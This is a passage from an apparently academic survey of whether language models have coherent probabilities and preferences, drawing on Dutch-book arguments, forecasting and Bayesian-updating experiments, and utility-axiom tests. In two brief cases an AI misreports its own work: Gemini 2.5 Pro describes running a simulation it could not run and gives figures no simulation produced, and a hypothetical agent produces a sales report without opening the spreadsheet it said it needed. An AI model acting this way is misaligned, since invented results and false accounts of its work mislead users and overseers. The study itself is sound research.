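Suppose the Reds and the Blues can't both win the league, and a model is asked whether the Reds will win (A), whether the Blues will win (B), and whether either will win ("A or B"). If it gives "yes" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, those probabilities are coherent. But if the software always picks the most likely word, the model will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B".

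This is not yet very damaging, because a person with the same credences who had to answer yes or no might well say the same three things. Goldstein also notes that some philosophers think it is fine to assert one's best guess. Yes-or-no answers leave out degrees of confidence, so he turns to a model that has to state a number.

Imagine that the model's probabilities for its possible answers come from three hypotheses about how likely A and B are. Each hypothesis is coherent.

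| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model outputs 30% as the probability of A because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.3. It outputs 40% for B for the same reason. For "A or B", the second and third hypotheses both give 30%, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model outputs it. This forecast should be 70%, the sum of the other two.

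A bookmaker can exploit this with tickets that pay $100. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it down $40. It stays down $40 whatever the result, because if either team wins, it collects $100 and pays $100 to the holder of the ticket it sold, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts instead. Their credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", so the three credences are coherent. Averaging coherent forecasts always produces a coherent forecast, but choosing the most probable answer to each question may not. Chatbots often pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes matters worse because the model may then give two different answers to the same question.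 Goldstein makes a parallel argument about preferences.

The argument assumes that the model is semantically coherent, which means that its probabilities for words fit the meanings of the questions. For instance, "yes" to "Is A true?" must be as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". The argument also assumes that the model is uncertain about likelihood claims, so that it spreads its probability over several answers to "How likely is A?" and each gets less than half.

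A model could avoid this result by violating the first assumption in a specific way, for example by fixing its answers on A and B and then making its answer on "A or B" match them. Goldstein thinks this would make it worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually also accept "A or B". He defends the second assumption on similar grounds, arguing that texts disagree about how likely things are, so a good predictor of text will spread its probability over many numbers.

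That defence applies much better to a model fresh from pre-training than to a modern chatbot. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for concentrating its probability on the right one. A reasoning model can also write out the averaging before it answers, and "0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% =" has only one sensible continuation. Goldstein considers a version of this in which an earlier stage inside the network does the averaging, but he expects training to work against it.

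He himself accepts another way to avoid the conclusion. The argument concerns questions put to the model in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text from which it computes the next. If A and B are mutually exclusive and it has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, a model that has learned the probability axioms can infer that its answer for "A or B" must be 70%. So there might be a coherent believer for each conversation even if there is none for the model as a whole.

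### Separate conversations and single ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested almost exactly this contrast. They took forecasting questions about politics, technology and the economy and wrote variants whose probabilities are related by the probability axioms. Some asked about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should sum to 100%. Others asked about six increasingly strict thresholds, where the probability should never rise from one threshold to the next, and others described one event in two ways. There were ten scenarios of each type. Three models answered every question twice, once in a separate conversation and once in the same conversation as related questions.

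When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model from 2025, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would do neither. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

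Within a single conversation, the violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, which is older and does not reason before answering, also improved markedly.

The high rates should be interpreted with care because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. The models' settings also left some randomness in their answers, so two answers may differ by chance. A few pairs of questions describe slightly different events. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Filbry and colleagues counted Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% as a violation, though on a strict reading they are coherent. None of these problems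 explains the answers of 35% and 88% for Taiwan.

Goldstein predicted the improvement within a conversation, but it is easy to achieve. Once a model has given the Democrat 50%, it only needs to subtract that from 100 to answer the other question. Had the other question come first, the model might have answered 55% and then given the Democrat 45%. Each conversation would be coherent, but the Democrat's probability would be 50% in one and 45% in the other.

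*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the size of models' incoherence as well as its frequency. The researchers gave 15 models the recent returns of unnamed stocks and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. A computer then found the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit against each model's answers. In one bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. An opponent who buys one-dollar tickets on the first two at those prices and sells one on the third is guaranteed 3.3 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three tickets.

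By this measure, the football fan with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in the two finalists loses five cents per dollar staked. The most coherent model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, lost about a fifth of a cent on average, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost about 20 cents. Irrelevant remarks had a large effect. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when they added that their gut feeling was 70%. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in one query, its incoherence almost vanished.

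The researchers put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and for 95% of the questions it gave the same answer every time. If the model had at most a 50% chance of giving any one number, all five answers would agree at most one time in sixteen. So in this task the model was not uncertain in the way that Goldstein's second assumption requires, yet its forecasts were still slightly incoherent. The incoherence must have come mainly from something other than randomness in its answers. The model may simply work out each probability separately, in a slightly different way each time, with nothing to make the results consistent.

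The strongest recent models come closer to meeting. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which links a direct answer to an answer by cases. In one item, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and each paper is either careful or careless. The records imply a probability of 0.258 that one of them, a gazette, is careful. If it is, the chance of closure is 0.114, and if it is careless, the chance is 0.374. The overall chance of closure should then be

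0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by the parts it had given. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other models had larger gaps, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, had the largest.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which helped to separate unsteady answers from inconsistent judgements. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps changed with the wording and mostly cancelled out, so averaging a few answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings. These estimates are based on 57 items and have wide margins of error.

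Potash's questions came with all the relevant records attached, so every conversation started from the same evidence, and for many items the answer was a calculation that any competent solver would get right. This may explain why the answers were very nearly coherent across separate conversations, a result that looks like evidence against Goldstein. It also complicates the explanation that Filbry and colleagues suggest for their own result, that separate conversations lack a common representation to draw on. All seven models were nearly coherent on items that stated every probability and had only a simple hidden cause. The answers were less coherent when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts. Nobody can calculate the chance of a blockade of Taiwan from a page of records, so on questions like that a model needs a settled opinion of its own for its answers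 to agree.

### Revising probabilities when evidence arrives

Filbry and colleagues then asked whether models update correctly. They used two games, with 40 runs of each.

In the first, a version of Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. The true probability that a given animal fits an answer is unknown, so the test checks whether the model's own ratings are consistent with each other. For example, the answers so far might be that the animal is active at night and lives in trees. When asked about each answer separately, the model might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 for an aye-aye and 0.9 and 0.3 for a raccoon (these numbers are invented). Starting from equal priors, Bayes' rule multiplies each pair to get 0.81 and 0.27, so the aye-aye should have a probability of 0.75. If the model is then asked how well each animal fits all the answers so far, and its ratings make the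 aye-aye only 0.6 likely, those ratings and its separate ones together violate Bayes' rule.

The second game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs. The model receives an exact description of how the properties of invented proteins vary, along with the results of experiments. In one small example, the unknown protein is equally likely to be any of four, and an experiment measures one of its properties at −1.47. That value is ordinary for a protein called Xylocorein (probability density 0.354), rare for Nebulase (0.012) and practically impossible for the other two. The probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 0.643. It correctly favoured Xylocorein and ruled out the last two, but assigned far too much probability to Nebulase. With reasoning turned on, it wrote out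 the formula, calculated each density and arrived at 0.967.

Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from Bayes' rule within a few steps in both games. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a perfect Bayesian player did. The weaker models did little better than chance in the protein game. With reasoning, the three models capable of it computed the protein probabilities almost perfectly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

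Part of the improvement for the animals may come from a change in how the researchers measured credences. For models without reasoning, they used the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", but they had the reasoning models state numbers. The protein comparison doesn't have this problem, because the models stated numbers throughout.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer. Such problems are usually solved by simulation, in which a computer draws many random cases and counts how often each protein produces the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. In the example below, it could not run a simulation, but it described running one and gave figures that no simulation had produced. When told not to simulate, it reasoned roughly from averages and wrongly ruled out two possibilities. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program and got very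 close to the right answer.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

The zeros are the worst errors here. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero, and no later experiment could raise the probability of Luminase or Somatoplexin.

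Only Gemini took the test with code. Not every model invented a simulation as Gemini did, since Gemma noticed that it couldn't run one. The models in both games were fairly small or more than a year old. Better models now exist, so the failures are weaker evidence of what AI can do today than the successes are.

The updates discussed so far were ones that somebody asked for. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) examines updates that happen simply because a sentence appears in the text. The researchers studied models with up to about 15 billion weights and no training beyond pre-training. In one item, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and names a favourite author. The researchers measured how much more probable the remark is after the speaker has named Jane Austen than after William Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, putting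 the remark first should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by the same factor.

A language model can fail this test even though it works with probabilities from start to finish. By construction, the probability of "Austen" followed by the remark is the probability of "Austen" times that of the remark given "Austen". But the test also uses the two sentences in the opposite order, which makes a different string, and nothing in the way a model works forces the two strings to have the same probability. A model that gets this right has learned that the order of the sentences makes little difference to what they are evidence for.

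The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the shifts in a model's degrees of belief that Bayes' rule predicts and the shifts that occur. It is 1 for a perfect Bayesian and would be about 0 for a model whose beliefs shifted at random. It rose from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, and model size predicted it very well across all the models.

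However, correlation ignores the size of the shifts, and every model shifted too little. Even that Qwen model typically moved only about 48% as far as it should have on a logarithmic scale. If a remark is eight times as likely from an Austen reader, the odds on Austen should rise eightfold, but moving 48% of the way on that scale raises them less than threefold. The researchers don't know why the models fell short, though the shortfall was larger for more surprising remarks.

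A model's probabilities can also change when it has learned nothing. A Bayesian can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction, because anyone who knew they would be more confident tomorrow should be more confident already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tested it by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer left in the text. The models' probabilities drifted early in the series. Saying "Canberra" three times adds no evidence about Australia, but a run of identical answers does help a text predictor predict what comes next.

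### Coherent, calibrated and true

None of these tests measures whether the forecasts are good. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These credences are absurd, but they are coherent, so no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against the forecaster. Updating won't correct them until a stock does something the forecaster considered impossible, and Bayes' rule is undefined in that case.

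A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Checking this requires a record of outcomes, while checking coherence requires only the forecasts.

Imagine a town where half of the days are windy. It rains on 70% of windy days and 30% of still ones. When asked whether it will rain, the local forecaster checks the wind and says 70% or 30%. When asked whether it will stay dry, the forecaster ignores the wind and always says 50%. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since the rain forecasts match how often it rains on windy and still days, and half of all days are dry. But on a windy day the forecaster gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain, which adds up to 120%.

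A company that checks only calibration could easily miss this kind of fault. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer describes it as trained for calibrated decisions. Each test item had exactly one correct label out of three. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should have summed to 1 but were off by 0.064 on average, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1. A program that flags a case whenever the probability passes some threshold might act differently depending on whether its author wrote the question with a "not".

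Coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models ranked in a similar order on coherence and accuracy, although they differed about a hundredfold in incoherence and very little in accuracy. Potash found that within every model, answers that clashed with the model's other answers were further from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The pattern is still useful, since a user can check a model's answers against one another long before anyone knows the outcome.

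Making a model more coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate, though. For each of Potash's seven models, when the direct answer differed from the one implied by its parts, the direct answer was closer to the truth at least half of the time.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take account of evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares the model's conclusions with those that follow from the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some procedures were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow rules of thumb learned in training, and these often led to better results on the task.

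This can happen because, as Chen and colleagues also explain, Bayes' rule carries a person's wrong assumptions into the answer. Joe, from the earlier example, has about a 23% chance of being a heroin user after one positive test. The test wrongly flags one non-user in ten, but a doctor who believes it flags only one in a thousand will reach 97% by Bayes' rule. A colleague who has the same false belief but is in the habit of not trusting any one test too much might say 50%, which is much nearer the truth. Similarly, if some of a model's beliefs about the world are wrong, some resistance to its own conclusions can help it, though correcting those beliefs would be better.

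### Which numbers are the credences?

The studies so far have measured different things. Some asked a model to state its degree of belief as a number, and others calculated a number from the probabilities of the model's possible words.

| Work | What counts as the model's credence | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues, forecasts and proteins | The number the model states | The axioms, or the exact Bayesian answer |
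| Filbry and colleagues, animals | Probability of "Yes", or a stated number for reasoning models | The model's own answers on single questions |
| Andrews and Sarkar | The number the model states | The nearest coherent set of forecasts |
| Potash | The number the model states | The model's own answers by cases |
| Imran and colleagues | Probabilities of phrases in a text | The model's own probabilities in another order |
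| *From Drift to Coherence* | Probabilities of the possible answers | The same probabilities earlier in the series |

How a model's degrees of belief are measured makes a large difference to how coherent they appear. Li and colleagues put identical questions to one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning turned off, and measured its degrees of belief in two ways. The first used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, much as the Minimal Assent Connection recommends. The second had the model write down a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second. They were usually too low with the first method and slightly too high with the second. By the first method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

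If a model has one credence in each claim, at least one of these readings is wrong. The word probabilities are more plausibly internal because they come directly from the network, so *From Drift to Coherence* treats them as the model's internal beliefs. But they are also probabilities of particular words, and a model could favour starting its answer with "no" for reasons unrelated to the claim. A stated number is about the claim, but it is also text, and it may reflect the habits of people who write down probabilities. They tend to prefer round numbers and sometimes claim more confidence than they have.

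*BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether flattery of the user distorts a model's updating, defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked, without assuming that these match anything inside the model. This is sensible for many purposes. A farmer who asks a chatbot about frost will act on the probabilities it gives, and if those for frost and no frost add up to 120%, they can mislead the farmer even if the network's internal states are coherent.

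Whether the model is irrational depends partly on whether its credences are incoherent or it only reports them badly. A person with coherent credences who reports them badly is a poor communicator, but their beliefs are still coherent. Goldstein allows that a language model could be like this. It might have coherent credences inside the network, either in the word probabilities or in activity that a probe can read, even though its stated forecasts are incoherent.

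Goldstein doubts that such states would be beliefs, because beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires. Somebody who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. A word's probability leads directly to the word, because the software picks words by how probable they are, not by how much good they would do. Goldstein adds that probability and value follow different arithmetic. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B exclude each other, while the expected value of "A or B" is an average of the two values. A system that works with probabilities therefore can't simply serve as one that works with values.

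The objection shows that a word probability isn't a belief just because it is a probability. It seems weaker when applied to an agent that writes out its deliberations. Such an agent may write that a file has a 70% chance of being corrupted, that checking would take a second and that a mistake would waste an hour, and then check the file. The stated credence has combined with a goal to produce an action, even though software picked every word by its probability. Human decisions also depend on neurons that fire according to chemistry, and we don't conclude from this that desires play no part in them.

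One can test whether the written credence explains the action. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks whether the probabilities that models state fit the decisions they make. It treats this as a separate question from whether the probabilities obey the axioms, because a decision maker could sincerely hold credences that don't form a proper probability distribution. The football fan's credences, for example, are incoherent, but a fan who pays the matching prices for both tickets plainly holds them. Conversely, a model might state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts.

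### Does calculating by Bayes' rule make a believer Bayesian?

The best results in this area come from models that were asked to work through Bayes' rule step by step. These results don't show that the models have Bayesian beliefs, even while reasoning, because conditionalization is a norm for how a reasoner's own credences should change when it learns something. In ProteinWorld, the researchers supplied the prior, the possible results and how probable each was, and the model worked out what follows from them. An actuary can likewise calculate correctly from a client's assumptions without believing the assumptions or the answer.

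People can also know how to do a Bayesian calculation but fail, on a particular occasion, to update their beliefs accordingly. A student can solve the problem about Joe in an exam and, a week later, panic over a positive result on a test for a rare disease.

Updating can be real even when it is done out loud or with help. A doctor who calculates with a pencil that there is a 23% chance that Joe is a user, and then orders a second test instead of a treatment, has surely come to believe that Joe is probably not a user. This is real updating because the result replaced the doctor's earlier opinion and guided what the doctor did next.

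By that standard, a language model's calculations sometimes qualify within a conversation, because the result stays in the text and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it. The evidence that later text does depend on it is weaker than the scores in the two games suggest. In the protein game, an ordinary program used the model's probabilities to choose the most informative next experiment. Success there shows that the probabilities were good enough to act on, but the program made the choices. Filbry and colleagues also ran a version of the animal game in which the reasoning models did everything themselves, including choosing the questions. They did about as well as an elaborate system that did the calculation outside the model. These models came closer to being guided by their own beliefs, although their instructions told them to work out how much each question was likely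 to reveal.

When the conversation ends, the update is lost because the model's weights have not changed, and the next user gets an answer from the old starting point. If the believer is the model, it doesn't conditionalize on what users tell it, but if each conversation has a separate believer, that believer may update correctly before it ceases to exist. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep a written record of their current probabilities, so that the probabilities carry over between conversations and people can inspect them. A system with such a record would be more like a single reasoner who learns over time.

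Most evidence reaches a model in passing, with no mention of probability, as in the remark about social observers. Imran and colleagues tested only small models without chatbot training. The largest shifted in the direction that Bayes' rule requires about three times in four, and usually not far enough. The researchers also doubt whether the probabilities of phrases show what a model would act on. A current reasoning model can get the protein problem right to three decimal places, but this doesn't show whether its opinions also move by the right amount when a user mentions a relevant fact without asking for a calculation.

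## Do AI systems choose as instrumental rationality requires, and must capable ones do so?

A forecaster needs only credences, but an agent that books flights or repairs software also needs goals. Instrumental rationality is the standard for the agent's choices. Philosophers often state it as a rule about intentions, while economists state it as a set of rules about preferences. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on their preferences, because they can easily offer a model two options and record which one it picks.

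### Ends and means

The means-end norm requires someone who intends an end and believes a step is necessary for it to intend that step or give up the end. A person who intends to study medicine and believes the entrance exam is compulsory, but does not intend to take it, breaks this norm. They could comply by deciding to take the exam or by giving up medicine.

The norm applies to bad ends as well as good ones. A burglar who intends to rob a house tonight, and believes he can't get in without a ladder, must find a ladder or call off the robbery. The norm doesn't give him a good reason to find a ladder, since calling off the robbery would also satisfy it.

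Suppose a user asks an AI agent for an updated sales report. The agent writes that it needs to open the latest spreadsheet first, then produces the report without opening it. If the agent has intentions at all, it has broken the norm of instrumental rationality by pursuing its end without taking the means it said was necessary. It would not have broken the norm by telling the user that the spreadsheet was missing and stopping there.

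The norm covers a single end and a step the agent considers strictly necessary. Most decisions involve several competing ends and steps that might not work, so a fuller theory has to cover how an agent should weigh them.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, state the theory as four axioms, given here with simple examples:

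- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a flat in Oslo or a flat in Lima, it never finds the two impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers coffee to tea, and tea to water, prefers coffee to water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10, then some gamble between $30 and $10 is exactly as good to it as a sure $20.
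- Independence: an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents its preferences, meaning that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In the earlier example of the walker and the umbrella, the utilities were given, but such numbers can be derived from an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy the axioms.

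Suppose an agent's best possible outcome is a week's holiday, with a utility of 1, and its worst is a week in hospital, with a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between them is exactly as good as an ordinary week at work. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of the holiday, the week at work has a utility of 0.7. By independence, every outcome in a complicated lottery can be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the holiday. The agent prefers the lottery with the greater chance. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

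The theorem shows that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

### The likeliest act and the best one

Goldstein argues that a text predictor can't satisfy these axioms, for much the same reason that its forecasts can't be coherent. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate conversations, to choose between pairs drawn from three acts, A, B and C. People's tastes differ, so the model spreads its probability over several rankings:

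| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The model picks A over B because the rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6. It also picks B over C and C over A, because the rankings that support each of those choices also total 0.6. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, and it will pay a small fee for each swap until it has the option it started with again. Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle, even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

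An agent that maximises expected value might be equally unsure how good the acts are, but it assigns each act a single number, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose the top place in a ranking is worth 2 points, the middle place 1 and the bottom place 0. Each of the three acts in the table then averages exactly 1 point, so this agent would be indifferent among them, while the text predictor pays for every swap. Goldstein concludes that picking the most likely description of an act is a different task from picking the act with the highest expected value, and that more computing power won't turn one into the other.

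He dismisses the training that follows pre-training as irrelevant because the software still picks words by their probability afterwards. This seems hasty, since reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of trading games and reward it according to how much money it has at the end. A model that trades in a circle, ending up with what it started with, pays three fees for nothing and scores worse than one that never trades. The training therefore lowers the probability of the answers that led to those trades. After enough training, the act the model is most likely to describe will tend to be the one that earns the most money.

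The correction covers only the kinds of choices that are rewarded, so practice at trading may not make a model consistent about pets or politics. The rewards can also have the same fault as the text. If human raters with different tastes judge each swap separately, a majority may approve of every swap in a series that leads back to the starting option.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach from Goldstein's and treats a model's output as a noisy choice among words, each with a utility. This works well for a single question, but preference cycles arise across questions. A model computes its probabilities anew for each question, so nothing guarantees that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will also prefer A to C. How often models' preferences form cycles therefore has to be measured.

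### What models choose when asked

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

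The researchers then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices. Since models waver, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², as though its utility came from a bell curve each time. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y)).

For example, if the averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

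As models got larger, utility functions of this kind fitted them better and cycles became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Goldstein argued only that cycles must occur, so their rarity doesn't refute the argument. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 1% would leave around 207,000 cycles that someone could exploit.

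The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. This held even without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average for the individual candidates.

Another of the team's experiments comes close to testing the means-end norm. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. For example, if the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. This suggests that the models value some things as means, although a model could value a means without taking it.

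Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms on models that included Llama 3.1 and small versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3. To test completeness, they offered choices such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then repeated each question with the options in reverse order. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that causes the death. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble on $30 or $10, and raised the chance of winning $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent chooser switches to the gamble once and stays with it. For independence, they mixed the same third prize into both options and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

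Violations were widespread among models that answered at once, and less common among models that reasoned first. But in the continuity and independence tests, the model is told to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction only has to work out that the gamble beats a sure $20 once the chance of $30 passes 50%, so its success is better evidence that it can do arithmetic and follow instructions than of what it prefers.

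The two teams also disagree about what counts as a violation. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent in the pooled data of Mazeika and colleagues. Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a violation of completeness.

Even a plain answer may not express a preference. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model Qwen3-8B wrote in its chain of thought that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money. It alternated between guesses about which answer the user expected before concluding that it should respond "Indifferent". Instructions about mood also made a large difference. When Tak and colleagues told the smaller Qwen3-4B to act frightened, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Expected utility theory allows any degree of caution, so a consistently frightened chooser violates none of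 its axioms. But the preferences may belong to the character the model is playing, as may the credences of a model told to speak as a flat-earther.

### How coherence fails

Many philosophers think that fitting a utility function to a set of choices proves little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took statements from the 500 and made some of them better or worse in small steps. In an invented example, a series about free speech might run from a right to criticise officials at home to a right to do so in print and in the street. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, it ought to prefer the improved version to B.

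One study used 100 ladders of seven rungs, each rung better than the one below, and had models compare every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder's win rate against a given statement should never fall as the rungs get better. Averaged across 16 model set-ups, this held in only 59.5% of cases. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time, so they could identify the better rungs.

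The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Curves without any dips still fitted the results closely, so the incoherence was frequent but often mild. Reasoning usually reduced it, as the share of cases without a dip shows:

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
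| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with a model's size. This can be reconciled with *Utility Engineering*, which tested for cycles among three outcomes picked at random from 500. Such outcomes are mostly far apart, so a model needs only a rough ranking to avoid a cycle. A rough ranking isn't enough for the test Ajayi and colleagues used, because neighbouring rungs are close together.

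The models failed mostly on certain subjects. With reasoning on, they passed the test 89% of the time for statements about lives and species, but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in the text they learned from. Goldstein would predict the same pattern, since a model spreads its probability over more rankings where writers disagree.

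A version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training passed 10.1% of the time, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. This gap may greatly overstate how much later training improves coherence, because the researchers measured the two versions differently. They read the early version's preferences from its word probabilities, which reveal dips too small to show up in 20 choices. A curve without dips also fitted the early version's results about as well as it fitted the finished model's.

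Results on moral choices are similarly mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, varying the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, including 10 of the 12 from GPT-5.2, the most consistent model.

All of these tests check selected consequences of the axioms. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes tests that leave nothing out, based on theorems which say that a finite set of choices fits some utility function if and only if it contains no contradiction of a certain kind. One of them, by the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns shopping. Suppose an agent has $10 each week:

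| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

In week 1 the agent could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so its choice implies that it prefers 2 apples and 4 loaves. In week 2 it could have bought the 2 apples and 4 loaves for $8, so its choice implies the opposite. No utility function that ranks more food above less fits both choices. Economists measure the inconsistency by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their original size, so the agent scores 0.8, while a consistent agent scores 1.

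Andrews makes a proposal and reviews earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in four kinds of budget problem, better than people in comparable experiments. Those problems had only two goods and few budgets, which limited the room for error. In another, models chose noticeably less consistently when given a role such as "biotechnology expert".

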